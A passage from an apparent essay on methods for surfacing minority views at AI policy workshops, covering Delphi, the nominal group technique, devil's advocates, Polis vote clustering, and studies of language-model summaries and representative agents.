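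Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident, and that those whose estimates rose tended to become more so. They take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But the students in Zurich also became more confident when they saw one another's guesses, though their collective estimate didn't become significantly more accurate, so greater confidence doesn't show that anyone learned something true.

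The study had no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker whose effect it measured. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher number afterwards. The published results include averages and the share of people above 40%, but no standard deviation, so they don't show whether the audience's opinions moved closer together.

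Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after study of an ordinary one-day workshop for AI experts. On existential risk, its participants would probably resemble the people in the adversarial collaboration more than the newcomers at Harvard. Eight weeks changed the collaborators' views so little that seven hours are unlikely to bring opposing camps together. When such a workshop reports agreement about the size of the risk, the organisers more likely invited people who already agreed or worded the statement loosely enough for both camps, or one camp kept quiet.

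The same experts may be newcomers to other subjects. A researcher who has thought about extinction for ten years may never have considered who is liable when a hospital's algorithm makes a mistake. One persuasive lawyer could sway her and most of the room within an hour. Such quick agreement may be genuine, but it may also rest on a single person's account, so an organiser should check whether anyone who already knew the subject moved the other way. At Harvard, two experts did, and the average alone would have hidden this.

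To notice such people, an organiser has to match each participant's answers from before and after the discussion, for example with a code that only the participant knows. Missing answers make this difficult. At Harvard, 153 people answered at least one of the two surveys, but only 89 answered both. At that rate, a workshop of thirty would have about seventeen people to compare.

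## Procedures that draw out minority views

An organiser who collects private estimates before and after a discussion can tell whether people changed their minds, but this doesn't help if nobody voiced the most useful view. Several procedures are designed to draw out such views, and each addresses only some of the reasons people hold back.

### Writing before anyone talks

The easiest procedure is to have everyone write down an answer before the discussion starts. Nobody can copy an earlier speaker, so the first answers can't form an information cascade. Writing also seems to make people harder to sway afterwards. In Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 version of Asch's experiment, subjects who wrote down their own judgement before hearing the others' followed the group's wrong answers much less often than subjects who wrote nothing.

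People also think of more ideas when they work alone. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that four people working separately usually produce more ideas between them than four people brainstorming together. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that much of the loss comes from waiting for a turn to speak. People in separate rooms also produced fewer ideas when they had to wait for one another.

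Around 1970 Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven built a whole meeting on this principle and called it the nominal group technique, because at first the participants are a group in name only:

1. Everyone writes down ideas in silence for five or ten minutes.
2. Going round the room, each person reads out one idea at a time, and the facilitator puts it on a board without comment until nobody has any left.
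3. The group discusses each idea in turn, mainly to make sure that everyone understands it.
4. Everyone ranks the ideas privately, and the facilitator adds up the scores.

In the second step of the nominal group technique, participants take turns adding ideas to the board, so a shy participant gets as much space as the chair. This may also help with a hidden profile, where the group needs facts that only individual members know, because each member has a turn to share them. In a 1974 comparison by Van de Ven and Delbecq, groups using the technique produced far more ideas than groups using ordinary discussion.

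People who read their ideas aloud can't be anonymous, and the final ranking can still hide a minority view. Suppose thirty people each give five points to their favourite idea, four to their second, and so on down to one point for their fifth. An idea that two people rank first and nobody else ranks gets 10 points, while one that everybody ranks fifth gets 30. An organiser can keep ideas anonymous by reading them from unsigned cards, and can keep minority views visible by publishing all the rankings instead of only the winners.

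### Delphi and the pull of the median

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi process in the 1950s. Participants don't need to meet. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, and a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the range of the middle half. Participants then answer again and may change their minds. After two or more rounds, the facilitator reports the final median as the group's answer.

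Anonymity protects junior people from senior ones, and it lets anyone change position without embarrassment. In 1968 RAND compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion by asking 14 groups of students almanac questions. More often than not, discussion made a group's estimates less accurate, while Delphi's anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the later experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi did better than a simple combination of people's separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary discussion in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods, so an organiser who can gather everyone in one room has little reason to prefer it to the nominal group technique.

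In a Delphi survey, people tend to move towards the figure the facilitator shows them, whether or not it is right. This fault matters more for minority views than for average accuracy. In 1971 Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant reported a Delphi survey on the goals of a school of education in which they had falsified the feedback on one item. Participants first rated the item below average, but after the false feedback showed a high rating, they rated it well above average.

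Suppose 24 of 30 panellists put the chance that a safety test is worthless at 10%, while the other six, who have seen an unpublished audit, put it at 60%. If the six see only the median, 10%, and move halfway towards it in each round, their estimates fall to 35% and then 22.5%. The median stays at 10%, and the facilitator reports growing agreement, although nobody has learned anything about the test.

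If the facilitator also passes on reasons, the other 24 can find out about the audit. Rowe and Wright (1996) compared panels that saw one another's reasons, panels that saw only statistics, and panels that answered again without seeing either. Accuracy rose in all three, so part of Delphi's benefit comes from reconsidering. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be improvements.

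Some facilitators ask for reasons only from people whose answers fall outside the middle half. This collects the right information, but it also lets busy participants avoid extra work by moving their answers towards the median. Asking everyone for a one-sentence reason would be fairer.

Organisers sometimes want participants to move towards the group's view. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, studied surveys used to decide which outcomes medical trials should measure. They found that seeing other participants' scores was an important reason people changed their own, and they recommend Delphi over a single questionnaire for building consensus. An organiser looking for dissent should keep the first-round answers, because dissenting views may disappear in later rounds.

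### Imagining that the plan has failed

Some people keep quiet because they don't want to seem disloyal to a plan their colleagues like. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem for them. The leader presents the plan and tells the team to imagine that it has failed badly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the planners look for ways to strengthen the plan. Since everyone has to explain the failure, no one stands out as a critic for finding fault.

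There is less evidence for premortems than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it, and cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. But that study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether they were right. In 2010 Klein and two colleagues found that a premortem lowered students' confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it did. This is an improvement only if the students were overconfident.

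A workshop could run a premortem on a policy proposal by asking participants to imagine that it is 2030 and the licensing law has failed, then explain why. Their answers won't show what they believe, since even a firm supporter of licensing can think of ways for it to fail. To learn what they believe, the organiser would have to ask each participant privately how likely each failure is.

### Devil's advocates and people who mean it

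A group can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, regardless of the advocate's own view. This guarantees some criticism even if everyone agrees. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that it works. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments that she and her colleagues published in 2001.

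In the first experiment, participants sat at a table with partitions between them and typed messages about how much compensation an injured person should get. The experimenters wrote all the messages that each participant believed came from the other three. Every participant favoured a low sum. In one condition, the other three appeared to agree. In another, one of them appeared to argue sincerely for a high sum. In the last, the same person appeared to make the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

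Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their own position. Nemeth concludes that role-played dissent can lead people to convince themselves that they were right.

The second experiment tested whether it matters what the devil's advocate believes. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. People who had faced an authentic dissenter offered more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any kind of devil's advocate. It made no difference whether the group knew that the advocate disbelieved the arguments, knew that the advocate believed them, or didn't know. The arguments were identical, so asking someone to play the part was apparently enough to weaken the effect.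 Nemeth suggests that someone playing a role shows no courage, and that others see no point in trying to change that person's mind.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already liked. Real disagreement among the members did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

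Reviews of the research support using a devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Coulthart reviewed methods for intelligence analysts and found moderate to strong evidence for the technique. In the experiment reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction.

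These results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no criticism, while Nemeth mainly compared one with a sincere dissenter. An organiser should therefore look for a real dissenter first and appoint an advocate only if an anonymous vote finds none. The studies also measured different outcomes. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, but a group can choose better between two options without thinking of any new ones.

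### Language models as dissenters

A language model can play devil's advocate without putting anyone's standing in the group at risk. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed a system that can also speak for a real dissenter. It takes part in a group's text chat, where a participant who disagrees with the majority can send it a private message. The system rewords the message and posts it as its own opinion. If nobody has sent anything, it writes a counterargument itself, so the others can't tell whether a person is behind any given post. It posts about once every eight human messages and checks that it isn't repeating itself. The paper describes the design but reports no test of it.

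In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the system with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered seniors towards a safe choice and juniors towards a bold one, and the juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group made one decision without the system and one with it. In half the groups the system posted only its own counterarguments, and in the other half it also relayed the junior's private messages. Only the juniors knew about the relay.

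| Juniors' averages | No system | Counterarguments only | Counterarguments and relay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Counterarguments made the juniors feel more satisfied and less marginalised, but not safer. One junior felt less conspicuous because the machine disagreed too, which resembles the effect of an ally in Asch's experiment. The relay was meant to protect the juniors but made them feel less safe. They typed more with it but did not send more messages, and the difference in typing was not significant after Lee and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

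The interviews suggest why the relay failed. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", and several juniors had to watch the group dismiss their own opinion. Nemeth's experiments offer a plausible explanation, since the relay removes the person who believes the argument and leaves something much like a devil's advocate. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could by having the system announce that a view came from an unnamed participant.

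Each version of the system had only twelve juniors, and they defended preferences the experimenters had given them. The groups' decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Neither decision had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether machine dissent leads groups to choose better.

### Reflection with a chatbot

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a language model before the discussion instead of during it. They assigned 1,173 people in the United States to 391 groups of three, which discussed work requirements for Medicaid, police use of live facial recognition, or federal money for public broadcasting. For seven minutes beforehand, some people talked with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing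 by themselves, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

Li and colleagues then had the same language model score the discussions for the quality of the arguments, respect for other views and efforts to reach agreement. About 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored above the median control group. The chatbot mainly helped groups whose members disagreed at the start. Groups that had only written by themselves did no better than the control groups.

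This result supports using the chatbot to improve discussion, but less clearly to draw out minority views. On a seven-point scale, the gap between a group's most extreme opinions narrowed by 0.56 during discussions that followed the chatbot, 0.45 in those that followed solitary writing and 0.37 in those that followed the video. Li and colleagues show that opinions converged in each condition, but not that the differences between conditions are more than chance. A group could also raise its quality score partly by looking for agreement, because the score includes attempts to build consensus. Before the discussion, 30% of people had already changed their rating of the policy while talking with the chatbot, compared with 17% while watching the video. An organiser who uses such a chatbot should therefore record people's opinions before they talk to it.

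Writing alone had a drawback too, as it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. This may be because they had to defend their position in writing. A workshop that only needs a record of people's views can ask for an answer and a one-sentence reason.

### Faults in the outlier prompt

The Collective Intelligence Project's prompt asks participants for their least common opinions, which gives anyone who wants to seem original a reason to exaggerate. People try to seem original even when they order a drink. Dan Ariely and Jonathan Levav reported in 2000 that customers who ordered beer aloud at a table chose a greater variety than those who ordered privately, and enjoyed their beer less. An organiser can reduce exaggeration by asking for opinions that participants would act on and letting the vote determine which are rare.

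Participants may also invent an opinion because someone has asked for one. In a survey that George Bishop and colleagues published in 1980, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. The organiser should tell participants that they may leave the form blank, and ask anyone who offers a view whether they held it before that day and what decision it would change.

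Lee and colleagues point out that anonymous feedback often fails in small groups because a unique opinion reveals whose it is. Someone from outside the group can rewrite all the statements in the same plain style and remove identifying details. Participants should approve the new wording of their statements, since one junior participant in the South Korean experiment complained that the system had made an idea too formal. If the room contains only one lawyer, a statement about liability may still identify her. She should be told this before she submits it and be allowed to save it for the written report, where readers won't know who attended.

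### A half-day workshop for thirty people

The following timetable combines these procedures for a hypothetical workshop on what a national government should do about AI. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Time | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 9:00 | Everyone privately writes up to two opinions, each with a reason and a guess at how many of the thirty share it, and one relevant fact that the others may not know |
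| 9:15 | A speaker gives factual background, including the new facts, while an outsider merges and rewrites the opinions |
| 9:45 | Everyone votes anonymously on each statement and guesses how many will agree |
| 10:05 | The participants take a break while the organiser counts |
| 10:25 | Supporters defend the three most under-predicted positions, with 25 minutes for each |
| 11:40 | Everyone votes again in private |
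| 11:50 | Holders of minority views write a minority report, and the others write up the points of agreement |
| 12:30 | The workshop ends |

Participants write down their opinions before any discussion because the organiser can't recover independent opinions once people have heard one another. Beside each opinion, they guess how common it is, which shows whether they consider it an outlier. The question about facts is meant to uncover hidden profiles, where the group needs to combine facts that only some members know. No vote on opinions can uncover these.

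At 9:45 the participants still haven't discussed anything, so their votes are nearly independent. They guess at the same time as they vote because they would otherwise know the result. Suppose everyone takes a side and the list includes these six statements:

| Statement | Agree | Average guess | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government should hire its own AI testers before it passes more laws | 17 | 7 | +10 |
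| Officials won't read most of the incident reports that companies send | 14 | 6 | +8 |
| Liability law would achieve more than licensing | 11 | 5 | +6 |
| Companies should publish their safety test results | 27 | 24 | +3 |
| The government should ban the training of larger models | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Licensing large models is the best next step | 12 | 21 | −9 |

The organiser also has to count the opposite of each statement. Eighteen people deny that licensing is the best next step, but the average guess implies only nine, a difference of +9. The three positions to defend are that the government should hire testers first, that licensing is not the best next step, and that officials won't read the reports. The ban is the rarest view, but it isn't included because everyone already knows it is rare. A large difference shows that participants misjudged how common a position is among them, and the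 reasons behind it may be new to many people. It doesn't show that the position is true, for the same reasons that limit the surprisingly popular method.

The organiser announces the three positions but withholds the counts until after the second vote, because people may drift towards any number they see. Participants will still infer that these positions have more support than they thought. This drawback is acceptable because it may encourage a supporter to speak.

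Nemeth's results are a reason to ask for volunteers who believe the position to defend it, even though they give up their anonymity. If nobody volunteers, the organiser can read out the reasons from the 9:00 forms and say that participants wrote them. After a five-minute defence, people discuss the position in five groups of six, so that one forceful reply doesn't settle it for all thirty.

The second vote is private because a show of hands straight after a debate would encourage people to conform. Each participant uses the same secret code as before and gives a reason for any change. Suppose support for the statement about unread reports rises from 14 to 19 because six people start agreeing with it and one stops. If five of the six cite the same story from a former regulator, the organiser should say in the report that the shift rests largely on one person's account.

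The minority report has to be written after the second vote, which shows which views are still in the minority, and before participants leave. For each of these views, it gives the counts from both votes, the best reason for the view in words its holders accept, and the evidence that would change their minds. Participants who want to stay anonymous can submit text through the same form as in the morning. The majority may add a reply but may not edit the view. Publishing both counts keeps a record of any support a view lost during the discussion, possibly for bad reasons.

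Writing and voting take 45 minutes of each person's time, or 22.5 of the workshop's 105 person-hours. An organiser who can't spare that much should keep the first fifteen minutes and drop the second vote before anything else. Without that vote, the report can't show how the discussion changed people's views, but it will still include the views they arrived with.

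## How Polis and machine summaries treat minority statements

A minority view that someone has written down can still disappear when software sorts the votes or a language model summarises the statements. Polis, which the Collective Intelligence Project used for its outlier-opinion exercise, has a safeguard that protects groups that disagree with the majority but does little for someone with a single unusual opinion.

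### From votes to opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns votes into groups:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
3. It fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement.
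4. It reduces the table to a flat map by principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of statements on which people's votes vary most. People who voted alike end up close together.
5. It moves people who cast few votes outwards, because the filled-in averages pull them towards the centre. It multiplies their distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on.
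6. It sorts the people on the map into two to five clusters, choosing the number that best separates them. These clusters are the opinion groups.

Polis fills in missing votes with each statement's average, which can make people's views look more typical than they are. Suppose 20 people agree with a statement, five disagree and five pass. If agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as -1 and passing as 0, the average is 0.5. Polis enters 0.5 for everyone who hasn't voted on the statement, including anyone who would have disagreed.

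The map also leaves out most of the differences in how people vote. In a 2015 conversation about Uber in Taiwan, the first dimension captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6.2%. The remaining 72% or so had no effect on the groups. Some of it was surely noise, but participants who shared an unusual view on a subject unrelated to either dimension would not have shown up as a group.

Once it has the groups, Polis looks for statements that characterise each one. It estimates the share of a group that agrees as

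P = (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one-half when nobody has voted and keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. Polis divides P for the group by P for everyone else, then gives more weight to differences that are unlikely to be due to chance. It lists rejected statements only if it finds none that the group distinctively accepts.

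### Three groups in Oxford

The Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) describes a Polis exercise at Rhodes House in Oxford, in which 61 participants cast 551 votes on 20 statements. Polis found groups of 17, 21 and 8 people, which the organisers called "Innovation-Ready", "Supportive Reformers" and "Principled Sceptics". The organisers reported broad agreement on 14 statements and differences on the other six.

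To find agreement, Polis multiplies the groups' values of P for a statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this product is meant to counter the tyranny of the majority, since one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low. The last column below shows the product of the published percentages, without the added 1 and 2.

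| Statement, in short | Overall | Group of 17 | Group of 21 | Group of 8 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI company is better for an elderly person than being left alone | 67% | 79% | 40% | 83% | 0.26 |
| We should slow down on AI until we understand its effects | 64% | 31% | 79% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Families caring for a seriously ill person should be offered AI tools, even imperfect ones | 49% | 15% | 94% | 0% | 0 |
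| Companies may replace workers with AI only if they help them find new roles | 43% | 6% | 67% | 86% | 0.03 |
| New data centres will create good jobs for local people | 39% | 38% | 42% | 33% | 0.05 |
| AI in schools helps struggling students more than it harms learning | 25% | 47% | 8% | 0% | 0 |

The statement about families has more support than the one about data centres, but the product of its agreement rates is zero because nobody in the smallest group agreed. Adding 1 to each group's agreements and 2 to its votes would raise the product only slightly. The organisers didn't publish vote counts, but the percentages are consistent with 2 of 13 voters agreeing in the first group, 16 of 17 in the second and none of 7 in the third. Those counts would give a score of 3/15 × 17/19 × 1/9, or about 0.02.

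Suppose all 46 people in these groups vote on a new statement. The score depends on who disagrees as well as how many do.

| How the 46 people vote | Overall agreement | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone agrees | 100% | 0.82 |
| One member of the largest group disagrees | 98% | 0.78 |
| Eight people disagree: three, four and one from the three groups | 83% | 0.49 |
| All eight members of the smallest group disagree | 83% | 0.09 |

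Eight dissenters who vote alike on other subjects can therefore keep a statement off the consensus list. They have much less effect if their other votes differ, and a lone dissenter has almost none.

The protection also depends on how the software groups participants. If it had put the eight in the same group as the 21, the last score in the table would have been 0.67 instead of 0.09, with the same votes. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups, and says on its *Opinion Group* page that there is no one right way to find them.

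The three Oxford groups include only 46 of the 61 participants. The published map has an unexplained "Ungrouped" category. The other 15 people most likely cast too few votes to be grouped. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold*, Polis leaves people out of the clustering if they cast fewer than a minimum number of votes, often seven. Oxford participants cast only nine votes each on average, so a quarter of them could easily have cast fewer than seven.

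Polis calculates the consensus score from the groups alone, so people outside them can't affect it. Someone who came to submit one unusual statement and voted on only three others would have no influence on which statements the organisers reported as common ground.

The Oxford exercise was also small for Polis. Small and colleagues warn that the software needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements to work well. A workshop of thirty is near that minimum, so its organiser should treat the groups Polis produces as a rough guide and read the vote counts for every statement.

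### Divisive statements and rare ones

Polis lists the statements that unite people and those that divide them, and a rare view can be missing from both lists. Creative Commons' *Dispatches from Wikimania* (2023), an account of a workshop on AI with 31 voters, describes divisive statements as those on which opinions differ most. If nearly everyone disagrees with a statement, that is also a consensus.

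The variance of the votes makes the difference clear. If a share p of the voters agrees with a statement and everyone else disagrees, the variance is

4p(1 − p)

The variance of the votes on a statement is highest, at 1, when 15 of 30 people agree, and only about 0.25 when two do, as with the takeover of AI companies in the hypothetical workshop. A statement with so little agreement isn't divisive and has little effect on the map, which reflects the largest variations in the votes.

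Some statements that look divisive are mainly unclear. The Oxford organisers listed the statement about data centres among those that divided the groups, but agreement ranged only from 33% to 42%, and 36% of voters passed. At the Creative Commons workshop, three of the four most divisive statements also left more than 30% of voters unsure. An organiser who sees that many passes should ask whether people understood the statement before looking for opposing groups.

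The Cooperative AI Foundation describes only two statements from the July 2026 workshop in Seoul, so readers can't tell which of the others divided the participants, or whether a second unpopular view had a few committed supporters.

Oxford's full list also has a gap, because no statement on it had less than 25% agreement. The rarest opinions appear only as votes against popular statements. For example, 9% of voters disagreed that the United Kingdom should create a body with the power to shut down harmful AI systems. They may have thought the body would be too weak, too strong or redundant. Polis doesn't allow replies, so readers can't know which unless one of these voters submitted their own statement.

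### Which statements people get to see

Oxford participants cast 551 votes, only 45% of the total possible if everyone had voted on every statement. In Seoul the figure was 62%. When people vote on only some of the statements, the results depend on which ones they see.

Polis shows one statement at a time, in an order that is random but weighted. Small and colleagues give this formula for the weight:

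priority = [Pₐ × (1 − Pₚ) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Pₐ and Pₚ are the estimated shares of voters who agree and who pass. E is how far from the centre of the map a person would be if their only vote were to agree with this statement. N is the number of votes so far.

The last factor favours new statements. It falls from 9 when a statement has no votes to 2 after fifteen votes, then approaches 1. The first factor works against unpopular statements. Suppose two statements have five votes each, and all five voters agree with one and disagree with the other. If E is the same for both, Polis is 36 times as likely to show the popular statement next. Some of the other 25 people in the room may support the unpopular statement, but the first five votes have made them much less likely to see it.

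Polis also shows statements less often when many people pass on them. If half of 30 voters agree with a statement and the rest pass, its priority is about a quarter of what it would be if the rest disagreed, again with the same E. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions a debate over whether this penalises experts, whose technical language may lead others to pass. An engineer's statement that a proposed safety test is easy to cheat on could receive fewer votes for this reason.

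The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* points out that any approved statement can still come up for any participant. But participants who have already left won't see statements submitted later. Suppose that in a workshop of thirty people, a statement is submitted at the end of the day, and only five people vote on it, one of whom agrees. Anywhere from one to 26 people in the whole group might agree with it. The statement also barely affects the map, because the 25 missing votes are filled in with the statement's average vote.

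Asking participants to return through the day, as the Collective Intelligence Project did, reduces this problem. A small workshop can avoid most of it by closing submissions before voting starts and having everyone vote on every statement. The order of the statements then matters much less, and few votes are missing.

Organisers should also hide the results until voting ends, since the Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that participants may otherwise see full or partial results while they vote.

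### When a language model writes the summary

Polis groups people without analyzing the text of their statements, so someone still has to explain the results in words. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Anthropic's language model Claude could do this. The researchers, from the Computational Democracy Project and Anthropic, gave Claude statements and votes from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, about how to improve the area.

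Claude's summary listed the topics people agreed on and those where views were mixed. It covered the remaining comments in one sentence: "A few lighthearted or isolated comments did not show clear agreement or disagreement." A reader couldn't tell what those comments were. The researchers considered the summary consistent with their own analysis, which may be true of the main themes.

They also proposed a check that an organiser could use today. After someone writes a summary, a language model rates how well the summary represents each statement, and a person looks at the statements with the lowest ratings. This would draw attention to an omitted view even if only one participant held it.

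In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to measure how much summaries neglect minorities. They collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives, and had language models summarise each set. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well a summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

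They identified minority opinions by asking participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and by using software to find answers whose meaning was unusual compared with similar answers.

| Opinions compared with all the others | Tariffs | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant thought most people disagreed | Up to 0.08 lower | About 0.02 lower |
| The software found the answer unusual | 0.03 lower on average | 0.04 lower on average |

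When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps don't come from comparing a small group with a large one. They are still modest, ranging from about a sixth to about two-thirds of a point on a five-point rating, where one point equals 0.125 on the scoring model's scale.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring model. Its scores correlated with people's judgements at only about 0.48, though this was better than the general-purpose language models tested. If the model tends to underrate hesitant or oddly worded opinions, its scores would show a gap even if the summary were fair. The test with random opinions can't rule this out, because random opinions aren't especially hesitant or oddly worded.

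The two methods also identified mostly different people. On tariffs, the published figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 participants were identified by both methods, compared with about 12 expected by chance. One person who felt in the minority had written only that the effects were uncertain and more data was needed, as had many others. Another participant, who used AI to help ferment kombucha, didn't feel in the minority at all.

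This is direct evidence that people are poor judges of whether their opinion is unusual, which limits what a prompt for outlier opinions can find. But the kombucha example also shows that the software detects unusual subject matter, which need not involve any disagreement. An organiser needs votes to learn whether fewer than half the group hold a view, because neither method measures this.

In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for using AI to help more people deliberate, but they accept that preserving minority perspectives in machine summaries is still difficult. They cite this study as evidence and two of them helped write it, so their paper isn't an independent check on the result.

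### One statement for the whole group

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, tries to write a statement that a whole group can accept. Participants write their own opinions. A language model then drafts several group statements, and the system selects one by predicting how each participant would rank them. Participants criticise the selected statement, and the model uses their criticisms to write a new version. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported in 2024 that people often preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and that successful statements incorporated dissenting voices while respecting the majority's position.

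The criticism stage lets members of a minority object to the draft before it becomes final, which an ordinary summary doesn't allow. But the process still aims to produce a single statement. Suppose that two of thirty people want governments to take over the leading AI companies. After they object to a draft about licensing, the new version might add that "some participants favour a larger public role". All thirty could accept this, and a reader wouldn't know that anyone had proposed public ownership.

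Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that using language models with Polis risks creating "illusions of consensus", meaning generic statements that many people can accept but that hide the conflicts among those people. She describes a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial because it saw no connection between the statements Polis labelled as consensus. Her evidence comes from press coverage and the developers' public statements, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The risk is greatest when an organiser publishes the common statement without the opinions that went into it.

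### Agents that argue on someone's behalf

A language model can also take a participant's place in the discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another model drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

The researchers first had agents representing simulated people hold 1,000 discussions on how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the result. This suggests that such agents may not defend unpopular views. The researchers therefore switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another.

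They measured how close the group's final budget was to the one each simulated person had wanted. For example, if someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the similarity is 80 out of 100, because 20% of the money would have to move. Across 5,947 discussions, several things brought the outcome closer to a person's wishes:

- The person told their agent to write longer messages.
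- The person told it to be less cooperative.
- The agent stated the person's preferences as numbers.
- The agent spoke later in the round.
- The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four other models tested.

Two people with the same opinion could have different amounts of influence because of their settings. A polite person with a rare view would have less influence than a stubborn one, and the final budget wouldn't show why. These are average effects, so they don't tell us whether people with unusual preferences gain or lose from having an agent.

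In another experiment, with 746 real people, participants preferred being represented by an agent to giving their input to a single AI system, but most preferred to take part themselves. Participants can judge whether a process felt fair, but if their view is missing from the final policy, they also need to know whether their agent raised it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes two projects that let people check how AI represents their views. In Habermolt, a debating system from Singapore, users can read what their agent said for them and correct it. Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that collects policy ideas through a chatbot, accepts the chatbot's summary only after the citizen confirms it.

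### What a report should publish

A short summary at the front of a workshop report does little harm if readers can find the rest behind it. The organiser should publish:

- the full text of every statement, including those that moderators removed or merged, with the reason for each decision
- the number of people who agreed, disagreed, passed and didn't vote, for the whole room and for each opinion group
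- the number of people outside the groups and the rule that excluded them
- the time at which each statement became available for voting
- the minority report, or at least a separate list of the statements with the fewest agree votes
- the prompt and model behind any machine summary, and the statements it represents worst

Counts are more useful than percentages in a small workshop, because "20% agreed" could mean one person out of five or six out of thirty, and only the second is much evidence of what the whole workshop thinks. The removed statements also matter, because moderators can cut many of them. In the Taiwanese conversation about Uber, moderators reduced nearly 200 statements to 98, partly by removing those that seemed to repeat a sentiment already expressed. Readers who can see both a removed statement and the one it seemed to repeat can judge whether they made the same point.

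The organiser shouldn't publish each person's row of votes, even without names. A colleague who knows how someone voted on two or three statements could find the matching row and read the rest. Totals for very small groups carry a similar risk. If all eight members of a group voted the same way, anyone who knows who is in the group can tell how each of them voted. The organiser can combine a small group's figures with another group's, as long as the report still includes the small group's objections.

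## Whether outlying forecasts about AI proved right

A minority report is worth writing only if minority views are sometimes right. One way organisers can check is to compare AI forecasts from years ago that gave dates and numbers with what has since happened. Here, an outlying forecast is one far from its group's median, whether or not the forecaster knew that.

### Forecasts from 2022

The 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters failed to agree about extinction also included questions that could be checked within a few years, and 38 of them had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

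| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
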